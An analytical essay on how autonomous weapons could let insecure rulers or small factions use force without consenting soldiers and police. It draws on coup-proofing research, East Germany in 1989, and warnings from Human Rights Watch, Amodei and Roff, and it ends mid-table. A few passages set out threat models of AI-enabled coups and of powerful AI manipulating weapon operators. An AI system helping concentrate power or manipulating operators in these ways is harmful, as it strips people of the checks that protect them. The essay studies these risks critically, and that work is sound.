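# Insecure regimes, autonomous weapons and the concentration of state power

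## Why does a ruler need the consent of soldiers and police?

Rulers hold power partly because soldiers and police obey them, and soldiers and police have always been able to refuse an order or turn on whoever gave it. Weapons that choose and attack their own targets could do much of the same work without people who might refuse. An insecure government or a small faction could then use force against its rivals, at home and abroad, with far fewer willing people than before.

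An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An early example is the Israeli Harpy. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives on the radar and explodes. A *remotely piloted drone*, such as the MQ-9 Reaper flown by American crews, has nobody on board, but a human operator controls its flight and attacks from a distance. The difference matters because a Reaper crew can refuse to fire. An *insecure regime* is a government whose leaders have reason to fear removal by a coup, an uprising, a rebellion or rivals in their own elite. A *coup* is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, using force or the threat of it. Milton Obote, who led one such regime in Uganda, came to fear his general Idi Amin and demoted him to limit his influence, but Amin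 overthrew him in 1971.

### The people behind a dictator

Political scientists call the people whose support a leader must keep to stay in power the *winning coalition*. The term comes from selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues developed to explain why some leaders last and others fall. In a democracy, the coalition includes a large share of the voters. In a dictatorship, it may be a fairly small circle of officers, party officials and businessmen, whose support the leader can buy with private rewards, such as money and posts, that would be far too expensive to give to millions. Smith (2023) tests an extended version of the theory, in which leaders make their governments more or less accountable depending on how likely they think a mass uprising or a coup is.

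Soldiers and police differ from other members of the coalition because they can remove the leader themselves. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures from earlier datasets showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the irregular changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Across every kind of state, 260 coups made up nearly 9 per cent of all changes of leader between 1919 and 2004.

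The *guardianship dilemma* is the problem that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. A ruler can escape it by doing without an army, as Costa Rica has done, but few states can safely do this. Some rulers keep the army weak and accept that it may lose to an invader or a rebel movement. Most rulers want a force that can fight, so they turn to *coup-proofing*, which is the use of measures that make a coup harder.

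Rulers most often guard against coups by choosing officers who would lose from a change of regime. Saddam Hussein drew heavily on his own Sunni Arab minority to staff Iraq's security apparatus, and Obote could count on fellow northerners more than on southerners. Rulers also scatter units, staff them with men from other regions, and force commanders to communicate through central channels, to make it hard for plotters to coordinate. Another form of coup-proofing, *counterbalancing*, splits armed power among rival forces that check one another. Plotters in the regular army would then have to defeat or win over a presidential guard, a party militia or an interior ministry force before a coup could succeed. Saddam's Republican Guard was one such force.

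These measures also make an army worse at fighting, since officers who cannot talk to each other cannot coordinate against an enemy. Many scholars add that rulers end up promoting loyal but incompetent officers. McMahon and Slantchev dispute this. They argue that a good officer with a small budget may be as dangerous to the ruler as a bad officer with a large one, but is cheaper, so a ruler who fears a coup should cut the budget and keep the good officers.

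Rulers can also share power. *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals (2009)* argues that this suits rulers who face a professional officer corps, because such officers can credibly promise to back a dictator who consults them and just as credibly threaten to oust one who does not.

All of this changes how a ruler depends on armed people, but it doesn't end that dependence. For example, a ruler who sets a guard to watch the army then depends on the guard.

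### Two models of a general's choice

McMahon and Slantchev built a formal model of the dilemma and found that, contrary to what one might expect, rulers do not run the greatest risk of a coup when a serious enemy forces them to build a large army.

The model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses a general, deciding how competent he should be and how privileged a social group he should come from, and gives him an army of a certain size. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever holds power afterward must face an outside threat, meaning any danger from outside the government, foreign or domestic. The general gets nothing if he loses either fight. A general who seizes power therefore inherits the ruler's enemy, and power is worth little to him if that enemy is likely to destroy him.

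An example with invented numbers illustrates their formula. Ruling would be worth 1 to the general, and his present position is worth 0.5. Attempting a coup lowers its expected value to him by 0.1. His army is four times as strong as the ruler's own guards, so a coup has a four-in-five chance of success. With no outside enemy, loyalty is worth 0.5 to him and a coup 0.7, so he attempts one. If there is also an enemy three times as strong as his army, which he would beat only one time in four, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.1, so he stays loyal.

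In this example, the army stays loyal only if the enemy is at least twice as strong as it is. If the ruler doubles the army, the enemy must be almost three times as strong as the larger force. This illustrates the old dilemma that a bigger army needs a much bigger threat to keep it loyal. Coup-proofing reduces the threat needed. If it raises the cost of a coup from 0.1 to 0.3, the general no longer gains from one even when there is no enemy.

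In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always find a combination of privileges and limits that keeps the army loyal, although sometimes the army ends up too weak for its job. Coups happen, they argue, because rulers lack this information. Generals specialise in judging threats and usually know more about them than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a small threat pays for a small army, which stays loyal but may be far too weak if the threat is larger than expected. A ruler who expects a large threat pays for a larger army, and if the threat turns out to be small, the general has both the means and the motive for a coup.

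This is persuasive for an invading army but less so for a crowd in the capital, because the general in the model cannot stay out of the fight and has no future if the outsiders win. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, drops both restrictions. In Paine's model, an army can betray a ruler by staging a coup or by declining to stop an uprising or a rebellion. Its choice depends heavily on how it expects to fare under the new rulers. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, because new governments need armies too, so their officers have little reason to save the old ruler. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason and only secondarily because of coups. A competent army will reliably fight for the ruler only against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite, officers included.

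In both models, a threat can make officers loyal to the ruler, but for McMahon and Slantchev this depends on the enemy's strength, and for Paine it depends on the enemy's intentions towards the officers. The models therefore give different predictions for a large, moderate protest movement, which is the case that matters most for repression at home. Paine's account seems the better guide there, since officers facing demonstrators who want elections can reasonably expect to keep their jobs and their lives even if the protesters win.

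The need for consent also explains why many rulers prefer an army tied to them personally. Paine's *Crafting the Dictator's Military* compares these personalist armies with professional ones. Personalist officers have worse prospects under any successor than professional officers do, so they have stronger reasons to put down a movement that is not revolutionary. They can be more effective at this even if they are less professional. Against a strong revolutionary movement, the ruler may need professionals, and the risk of a coup rises.

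Soldiers and police can also fail a ruler without being openly disloyal. In *Strength in Numbers?*, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) model a ruler who gives a security service a budget but cannot see how much its chiefs spend on security and how much they pocket. The split again depends on what the chiefs expect to happen to them after the regime falls. Chiefs who would lose everything with the ruler still spend only half the budget on security, because they want some wealth left to protect. Chiefs who expect to keep half of their takings after a collapse spend nothing on security. A large security budget can therefore be a sign of a corrupt service, and the ruler may not find out until the service has to act.

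### East Germany, autumn 1989

Dragu and Gieczewski's leading historical example is East Germany, whose Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was the largest secret police in the world relative to population. It had about 91,000 staff at the end. The regime still collapsed within weeks, and political scientists often say this happened because its armed personnel were unwilling to act. The record supports a more complicated version of that explanation.

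In early October, East Germans were leaving in large numbers through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and protests were spreading as the ruling party, the SED, prepared to celebrate the state's fortieth anniversary. The security forces still obeyed. On 7 and 8 October they broke up demonstrations in Berlin and other cities by force and arrested thousands of people, many of whom had nothing to do with the protests (Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv, *Keine Gewalt!*). Baestlein (2009), working from prosecutors' investigations, describes severe abuse of demonstrators and detainees on the anniversary.

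Mass arrests never followed, but the evidence that local Stasi offices disobeyed an order to begin them is thin. According to Dragu and Gieczewski, the party leader, Erich Honecker, and the Stasi minister, Erich Mielke, ordered "Plan X" on 8 October, a scheme to detain large numbers of people indefinitely under a state of emergency, and local offices ignored Mielke's directive to begin the arrests. They cite only a history of the Stasi by John Koehler for this. In the letter he sent to his commanders that day, as summarised in the Stasi Mediathek's *Anweisung Mielkes zur konsequenten Zurückdrängung aller gegen das DDR-Regime gerichteten Handlungen*, Mielke ordered only preparations. He put all staff on full alert and told district offices to be ready for offensive measures against gatherings. He also told them to prepare the arrest of people already under observation, so that these people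 could be seized at short notice "if necessary". The historian Walter Süß, who recounts the ministry's last months in a reader from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, does not mention a refused order either.

The events in Leipzig on 9 October are better documented. Some 70,000 people marched around the city's ring road after prayers for peace, while about 8,000 members of the security forces stood ready. Three days earlier the local newspaper had printed a letter, commissioned by the authorities, in which a militia commander threatened the protesters. Civil rights activists had answered with 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to refrain from violence. Faced with so many marchers, the Leipzig police chief suggested a retreat. Honecker could not be reached by telephone, so the acting secretary of the Leipzig SED decided on his own authority to revoke the order to take action, and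 the forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives this account. *9 October in Leipzig* differs on one point, stating that no order to intervene had come from Berlin. In both accounts, local officials made the decision after the leadership in Berlin had failed to direct them.

Strictly speaking, nobody in Leipzig defected. *Defection* means that soldiers or police refuse to carry out orders or go over to the other side, and the men at the railway station obeyed an order to withdraw. The ruler still depended on a police chief who had doubts and a party official who would not take responsibility for a massacre, and would have depended on them just as much if every policeman in the street had been willing to shoot.

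Fear largely explains why the forces held back. Süß writes that the Stasi worried above all that too much violence would spread the protest to the factories. The German broadcaster DW gives a more practical explanation, that the size of the crowd overwhelmed the forces, who had expected a violent protest and did not know what to do with a peaceful one. Both explanations rest on calculations about consequences and do not require the men to have sympathised with the marchers, although some may have.

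The leadership then split. The heads of the Stasi concluded that only a change at the top of the party could help, and Mielke backed Honecker's removal later that month. In selectorate theory's terms, Honecker had lost an essential member of his winning coalition. Political leaders could be reluctant too. When political methods had also failed, senior figures in the Stasi, the interior ministry and the party's security department considered declaring a state of emergency, but the SED's Politburo would not even discuss it. By early December citizens were occupying Stasi offices, and the staff did not resist violently because most of them no longer saw any point in it.

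A ruler also depends on armed servants for information, as East Germany shows. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989 (1992)* describes how the Stasi shared the party's ideological blinkers, gave it a distorted picture of society and so encouraged its opposition to reform. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler is in danger because the general knows more about the threat, whereas Honecker's secret police had enormous powers and still misjudged the threat along with him.

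### Does defection decide whether uprisings succeed?

The best-known attempt to measure how often the consent of soldiers and police matters is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's dataset of all known major resistance campaigns, violent and nonviolent, from 1900 to 2006. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) argue that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to win over the regime's supporters, including soldiers and police, because an armed campaign gives the government a justification for hitting back. In the book that followed, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) report that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones.

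Defection by the security forces increases the probability that a campaign succeeds by 60 per cent, according to E-International Relations' review of *Why Civil Resistance Works*. A one-in-three chance would rise to slightly better than even if that figure is a proportional increase, or to above nine in ten if it means percentage points. Levine, in notes on the same book, reports a separate finding that 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieve defections in the security forces. One reason, according to the notes, is that a movement with diverse members is more likely to include people with personal ties to the police, the army or the government.

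The figures alone cannot establish that defection brings regimes down. Many soldiers will change sides once they believe that the regime is finished, as Paine's model predicts of officers who expect to keep their posts under the next government. In such cases the campaign's coming success causes the defection. A campaign's size may also cause both defection and success, since a very large crowd is hard to disperse and is more likely to include relatives of the police. An economic collapse can bring people into the streets while leaving the army unpaid. Campaigns may also choose nonviolence where they already expect the army to waver, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is.

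A count of defections can also understate how much soldiers and police restrain a ruler. A ruler who suspects that the troops will refuse an order may never give it, or a local official may withdraw the order, as in Leipzig. In either case the order is not carried out, and there is no defection to record. These cases are much harder to count than mutinies, but they matter as much for judging what a force without soldiers would change.

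A later essay, summarised by the online education provider Saylor Academy, draws on a global survey of forty "dictator's endgames" between 1946 and 2014, meaning nonviolent mass protests in which the military ultimately decided whether the dictator survived. According to the essay, the type of regime and the army's own past violations of human rights explain much of whether an army shoots or defects. The second factor fits Paine's logic. Officers who have taken part in atrocities have more to fear from a new government and its courts, so a ruler who has already used an army for atrocities may find it easier to use it again.

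### When the troops obey

Many armies have fired on crowds when ordered to. Soviet and East German forces put down the East German uprising of 1953. In June 1989, four months before the Leipzig march, Chinese troops killed at least hundreds of people while clearing the protests around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. East Germany's government welcomed that crackdown, and the people who marched in October had good reason to fear a "Chinese solution". Security forces also shot demonstrators in Syria from 2011 and in Myanmar after the 2021 coup.

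The Chinese case also shows that a single refusal may achieve little. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The leadership replaced him, and the 38th went into Beijing. One officer's refusal stops a massacre only if the ruler cannot find another officer in time, and a ruler with several rival forces, staffed by people who would suffer under any successor, has usually prepared for such a refusal. Coup-proofing of this kind reduces both the risk of a coup and the restraint on repression. However, it is expensive and makes the military less efficient, and the ruler still needs some group of armed people who prefer this regime to the next one.

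## Who has warned of this danger, and how do they portray it?

Human Rights Watch gave an early version of this warning in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which it wrote with a clinic at Harvard Law School. It was the first major report on autonomous weapons by a civil society group. Most of the report concerns civilians in war, but in one paragraph, part of a passage on the value of human emotion, Human Rights Watch calls the weapons "perfect tools of repression for autocrats". It argues that even the most hardened troops can turn on a leader who orders them to fire on their own people, whereas robots would not identify with their victims and would have to follow any order.

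Thirteen years later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models, made much the same argument. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they need people to carry out their orders, and people are often unwilling to be too inhumane, whereas an autocracy with powerful AI would not have that problem.

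Human Rights Watch and Amodei both attribute refusal to obey orders to conscience. Political scientists put more weight on self-interest, and the evidence from East Germany supports this view. The difference matters for the people who would still command, repair and supply autonomous weapons, though not for the weapons themselves, which have neither motive. These people might never see a victim, but they would still consider what would happen to them if the ruler fell. The political scientist Heather Roff has developed the warning into an argument about the armed supporters a ruler needs.

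### Who would use the weapons, and against whom?

The 2012 warning describes an unnamed autocrat, in no particular country, who commands an army. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014) moves the setting from the battlefield to the street. It describes how police could use autonomous weapons to control riots and manage protests, and how state security forces could use them against the opposition. "Abusive autocrats" could then suppress protesters with a level of violence that might lead human forces to rebel.

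Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns, in a chapter on peaceful assembly, that the mere existence of autonomous weapons would probably deter people from demonstrating. It quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they rarely or never used it. This is a guess about how crowds would behave, and the historical record only partly supports it. The Leipzig marchers of 1989 turned out despite their fear of a massacre, but they could hope that the men facing them would heed the leaflets asking for restraint, a hope that protesters facing drones would not have.

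AI researchers and company founders warned of a wider range of abusers. In a 2015 open letter, a large group of AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons would reach terrorists, warlords, and dictators who wanted tighter control of their populations. Two years later, more than a hundred founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, warned the United Nations that despots and terrorists could use such weapons against innocent people.

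*Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017, is the best-known portrayal of this danger. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, made the seven-minute film with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. It opens with an executive demonstrating on stage a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off a small explosive charge. Swarms of these drones then kill American lawmakers, all from one side of the chamber, and later student activists, and nobody in the film can establish who sent them. *'Slaughterbots' Video Depicts a Dystopian Future of Autonomous Killer Drones* describes how the drones combine AI with data mining to find their victims.

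*Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from Russell's research centre CHAI, presents *Slaughterbots* as a warning about assassinations and terrorist attacks. The 2021 sequel, *if human: kill()*, depicts a future in which the weapons have become the tool of choice for any group that wants to attack a particular population, according to Jones (2021) in *Special Newsletter*. Where Human Rights Watch describes an autocrat, *Slaughterbots* shows a small faction removing its rivals without needing soldiers, which is half of the danger. The film does not show that faction governing, which would take a force that can hold a capital for months and is much harder than killing the people who used to run it.

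Amodei is more specific and ranks the potential culprits. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. Next are democracies with strong AI. They normally have safeguards that stop the army and intelligence services from turning on the population, but some of these are already eroding, and a government might get round them because AI tools need so few people to operate them. Then come undemocratic countries with large data centres, which their governments could seize, followed by AI companies, including by implication his own.

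This ranking is based mostly on means. It puts the countries with the best AI at the top, and Amodei worries less about North Korea, which is more repressive than most countries but has no significant AI industry. A ranking by motive would put insecure rulers higher, since a ruler who expects a coup next year has more use for obedient weapons than a secure one does. The two rankings would be more similar if insecure rulers could buy the technology they cannot build.

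Critics have objected to China's place on the list. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls it strange that Amodei cites the Chinese threat to justify helping the American government develop weapons, while conceding that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. His position is consistent, because he fears conquest abroad as well as repression at home, but the weapons address only the first. American drones might deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but they would not protect a demonstrator in Shanghai. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, also reports accusations of self-interest. Some critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the American immigration authorities track migrants. These interests are a reason to check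 Amodei's argument closely, but they do not identify an error in it, and his warning about democratic governments runs against Anthropic's interest, because the company sells to one.

Western writers see the danger at home as well as in foreign autocracies, though Amodei places it mainly in the latter. The victims in *Slaughterbots* are American lawmakers and students. Human Rights Watch writes of abusive governments in general, and a 2025 report by Forethought researchers on coups carried out with AI explicitly includes established democracies among the countries at risk.

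### How capable would the machines have to be?

In 2012, Human Rights Watch argued for a ban largely on the grounds that autonomous weapons could not obey the laws of war. It said they could not tell a frightened civilian from a fighter, or weigh the expected deaths of bystanders against the value of a target, because these judgements need a human understanding of context and intention. The warning about autocrats does not depend on these limits. A ruler who wants to clear a square by force may not care if the machine confuses peaceful and violent protesters, and may even welcome the terror that mistakes create. Progress in AI would therefore weaken Human Rights Watch's objection while making the weapons more useful for repression.

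*Losing Humanity* also contains a tension over obedience. Its passage on autocrats describes robots that would follow every order, but the next chapter, on accountability, describes them as unpredictable. There Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that calling a system autonomous implies that it may make choices its programmers did not expect. Both descriptions could be true of the same weapon, since it might never refuse an order and still carry it out badly. An autocrat could live with a drone that hit the wrong people in a crowd, but one that mistook his motorcade for a target would be as dangerous to him as a disloyal guard.

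The drones in *Slaughterbots* need only modest intelligence. They fly, recognize faces and carry a list of names. The film's makers say that they merely combined and shrank existing technologies. Amodei imagines a far more powerful force of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by powerful AI and coordinated across the world by an even more powerful AI. This force could defeat any army and suppress dissent by following every citizen around. He uses "powerful AI" to mean a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vast number of AI systems that outperform human experts. These systems would also speed up the design and manufacture of the drones and make them harder to jam. He notes that the drones in Ukraine, which show where warfare is heading, are not yet fully autonomous and are a tiny fraction of what might be possible.

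Warnings now also place the danger sooner. In 2012 Human Rights Watch thought fully autonomous weapons might become feasible within decades. Its 2025 report says weapons with some autonomy are not new, citing missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and drones that circle in search of a target, but notes that these have operated within narrow limits on target, place and duration. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls the military adoption of AI "a global phenomenon", although that covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets. Amodei expects the critical period for building his "country of geniuses" to come within the next several years.

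### A ban, or weapons in the right hands?

Human Rights Watch has called for a treaty since 2012. It first demanded a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, including those that a human supervises in name only, for example when one operator has to watch over a swarm of dozens of aircraft. Its 2025 proposal would prohibit systems that work without meaningful human control and systems that target people, and regulate the rest. The treaty would also apply to policing in peacetime, and Human Rights Watch justifies this with a legal analysis of six human rights principles. According to the 2025 report, at least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty of this kind. The makers of *Slaughterbots* also want a ban.

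Amodei thinks that democracies need autonomous weapons to defend themselves, as Ukraine has done with drones and Taiwan might have to. He would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, and supply AI to the armed forces and intelligence services of democracies. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He treats mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home as entirely illegitimate, but for autonomous weapons he asks only for great caution and safeguards, perhaps including oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants an international taboo under which some offensive uses of these weapons would count as crimes against humanity.

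His greatest fear about the weapons is too few "fingers on the button", meaning that one person or a handful could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Rulers used to be checked by their need for many soldiers, and this concern is closer to that check than a rule requiring human control is. A state could satisfy the wording of such a rule by having a loyal operator approve every shot, but the ruler would then need only that operator. Conversely, a drone force that chose its own targets might still be hard to misuse if several independent authorities had to agree before it could take off. A ban on autonomous weapons would also address his concern where it kept the ruler dependent on large numbers of soldiers.

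Amodei also responds to two arguments that a balance of power would be enough. Nuclear weapons might deter a conqueror, but he suspects that powerful AI could find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or blind the satellites that detect launches. A country could counter drones with its own drones, but only if it had comparable AI, and whoever leads may pull further ahead by using each generation of AI to build the next. Even if no country could overpower the others, each government could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own. This weakens his main remedy, arming democracies, because it addresses only the threat from abroad. For people already living under an autocracy, he offers little beyond denying chips to their government and making its conduct taboo.

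### Fact, fiction and the case for acting early

All these portrayals mix existing machines with imaginary ones. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, by Bareis and Bächle, argues that this is typical of the whole debate. The term "autonomous weapons" can refer to drones, ground robots, ships or even computer viruses, so it is often unclear what people are arguing about. Armies keep their newest systems secret, which makes claims hard to check. People fill in what they don't know with imagined details, many of them from popular culture, and these then shape investment, military planning and policy. Bareis and Bächle think weapons completely beyond human control remain largely a conceptual possibility.

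People disagree partly because they define autonomous weapons differently. Under the usual definition, which the US Department of Defense shares, autonomous weapons such as the Harpy have existed for decades. But nobody has yet built a machine army that can police a city in place of soldiers, which the claim about rulers requires in its strongest form. Writers who move from existing weapons to such an army without saying so make the danger look more established than it is. It is also a mistake to conclude that there is nothing to discuss because robot armies don't exist.

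*Slaughterbots* drew this kind of criticism at once. Jones acknowledges that some viewers called the scenario unrealistic. Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, gave the most specific objections in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2017. He accepted that someone could build a small drone of this kind, but he found three of the film's assumptions questionable or fanciful: that governments would mass-produce such drones, that nobody would have an effective defence against them, and that terrorists would obtain and launch them in huge numbers. His objections apply less to a government using the drones at home. A state could mass-produce them itself, and protesters are unlikely to have jammers or other defences.

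The usual reply is that governments have to consider weapons before they exist, because afterwards it is too late. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that changing course would become more difficult as armies invested more, and added in 2014 that delay could bring immature weapons into service and start a robotic arms race. A 1995 treaty set a precedent by banning blinding laser weapons before they had come into wide use. Bareis and Bächle do not dismiss invented futures either. They observe that scenarios carry expert knowledge to journalists, lawmakers and voters, and that armed forces themselves use fiction and war games to prepare decisions.

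The reply is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it does not make any particular scenario probable. A useful scenario lets readers test each step against evidence. Human Rights Watch's paragraph does reasonably well on this test, because soldiers do sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and a machine without a will of its own would not refuse for their reasons. The step to a leader who is "free of the fear that armed forces would rebel" is weaker, because somebody still has to run the machines. Amodei's scenario of billions of drones depends on forecasts about AI, manufacturing and politics all coming true.

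### How do Chinese writers present military AI?

The familiar images of killer robots and drone swarms are often American and European, as Bareis and Bächle point out, and other countries attach different meanings to the technology. Official Chinese writing treats military AI chiefly as a stage in the development of war that the country must not miss. The government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Chinese military scholars use a similar term, usually translated as "intelligentised" warfare, for fighting in which AI is used throughout command, intelligence and weapons. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), an American study of their writings, reports that some of them expect combat to become too fast for human commanders.

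Chinese diplomats present the dangers as arising between states. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China asked countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology, and called for weapons to remain under human control. In 2018 it had said that it favoured banning the use, though not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined extremely narrowly. To qualify, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started, strike indiscriminately and be able to evolve by learning on its own, among other things. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a ruler who feared his own guards would want it even less. The ban would not cover a drone force that the leadership could recall at any moment.

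Chinese policy presents the domestic use of AI mainly as a benefit. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) says that AI will help the authorities detect changes in the mood of groups, react to them early and maintain social stability. This concerns prediction and surveillance and does not mention armed machines, but it is close to Amodei's warning about AI that finds pockets of disloyalty and stamps them out before they grow. Chinese officials and American executives can each point to the other country as the main threat, which makes it easy to overlook the position of citizens facing their own government.

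### What do ordinary people think?

Public opinion on military AI could restrain governments. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which the polling company Ipsos began in late January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses were not lethal, such as analysing satellite images, and three were connected with killing. Within each group, the AI had progressively more authority, up to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Separate questions measured general attitudes, including whether respondents agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

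| Country | AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | AI destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
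| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) People agreed strongly that machines should never make these decisions alone, yet gave lukewarm support to a machine that does. The wording probably explains some of this, since the question described a defensive battlefield system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would have met more resistance.

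The averages may also make opinion of military AI look more favourable than it is. Many people rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess", and this was more common among those who objected to lethal autonomy on principle. In France, 28.5 per cent chose "cannot assess" for all six, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. Comparisons between countries are only approximate, both because these rates differ and because respondents in different countries may use the scale differently.

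The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on that seven-point measure went with 0.45 points more overall support, compared with 0.17 for a more favourable attitude to military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to overall support, although it clearly lowered support for the autonomous lethal system. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. They may think their own country cannot go without such a dangerous technology, but a survey taken at a single time cannot confirm this.

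The six uses targeted enemy supply routes, communications and units, and none involved police, protesters or a country's own citizens. The other questions about AI covered topics such as unemployment, the manipulation of voters and loss of control. The ratings therefore don't show whether respondents in China and Taiwan, where ratings were relatively high, would accept armed machines in the streets, or whether the doubtful British respondents would oppose them. Someone who accepts an autonomous weapon against an invading tank column might be horrified to meet one at a demonstration, or might support its use there against political opponents.

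## Would autonomous weapons free a ruler from armed supporters?

In a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Heather Roff argued that autonomous weapons might free a ruler from dependence on armed supporters. She based her argument on selectorate theory and focused on what an authoritarian ruler could do with the weapons at home. Most of the debate at the time was about whether they would make war more or less humane, or more frequent.

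### From paying supporters to frightening them

According to selectorate theory, leaders survive by keeping a winning coalition satisfied. On Roff's argument, this is hard to avoid because authoritarian rule depends on violence or the threat of it, and rulers have always needed other people to carry out the violence. Those people can be "corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle", so the ruler has to keep rewarding them.

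Unlike armed supporters, autonomous weapons do not need rewards or object to policies. Roff imagines weapons linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity and recognise faces, gestures or even intentions, so that one network could both find opponents and attack them. A ruler with such a network would not need a large force of police or militia. The remaining members of the coalition would have less to bargain with, and the ruler might frighten them into supporting him instead of paying them. Roff expects that states unable to develop these weapons would buy them, openly or on the black market.

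A ruler can frighten a crowd more easily than his own coalition, because the coalition's members run parts of the state. If he uses drones to intimidate his finance minister and army commander, the threat works only while whoever runs the drones stays loyal, and he cannot use the drones to frighten that person. He therefore still has to pay at least one supporter, probably very well. Officials threatened with death also have a reason to strike first. Feldstein argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* that AI helps autocrats deal with disloyal subordinates, but describes it as particularly effective against challenges from outside the regime.

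Roff answers two objections. The first is that rulers need large bureaucracies, whose staff want something in return for their support. She accepts this, but points out that every past system of repression relied on human beings, so past cases cannot show what would happen without them. The second is that people eventually rise up against constant surveillance and terror. She replies that whether they do depends on the type of regime, its technology and its access to foreign aid or other easy money. Her answers show that her scenario is possible, but not that it is likely. The lack of precedents is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of how such a system would work.

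More recent writers have revived the argument with more capable AI in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a totally loyal police force and army of drones and robots, and would then no longer need human supporters, who can abandon him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* extends the point to civil servants and the wider workforce.

China provides some evidence on whether rulers replace rewards with repression when technology allows it. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a dictator cannot tell radical opponents from moderate ones because everyone hides their views. The dictator therefore buys off the moderates with welfare and public services that go to everybody. Digital surveillance lets him find and arrest the radicals, so he can spend less on everybody else. To test this, Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they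 completed the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that began with population databases and identity-card tracking and later added street cameras.

Counties with a completed first-phase system spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly than elsewhere. Counties that piloted the street cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, a large increase over the county average of 0.13. This looks like the exchange Roff describes, but the people who lost out were ordinary citizens, not members of the winning coalition. The enforcers did not become cheaper either, because police officers still have to arrest the dissidents that databases and cameras find.

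### A few operators instead of thousands of police

A reader who replied to Roff's post suggested a nearer-term danger. Even if riot-control robots still needed a lot of human supervision, a ruler could use far fewer operators than police, check their behaviour through digital records, and put them in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists could watch over many unarmed operators. The reader also thought that robots could make repression less conspicuous. A machine does not have to shoot to save its own life, so it could use less lethal force and create fewer martyrs.

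Such robots would not be autonomous weapons, because a person would still control each attack. The ruler would still depend on people, but fewer of them. In an example with invented numbers, a government can suppress a protest only if 80 per cent of its staff obey, and loyalty costs $5,000 per person each year in bonuses, housing and other favours.

| | 10,000 police | 250 operators and technicians |
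|---|---|---|
| People who must obey | 8,000 | 200 |
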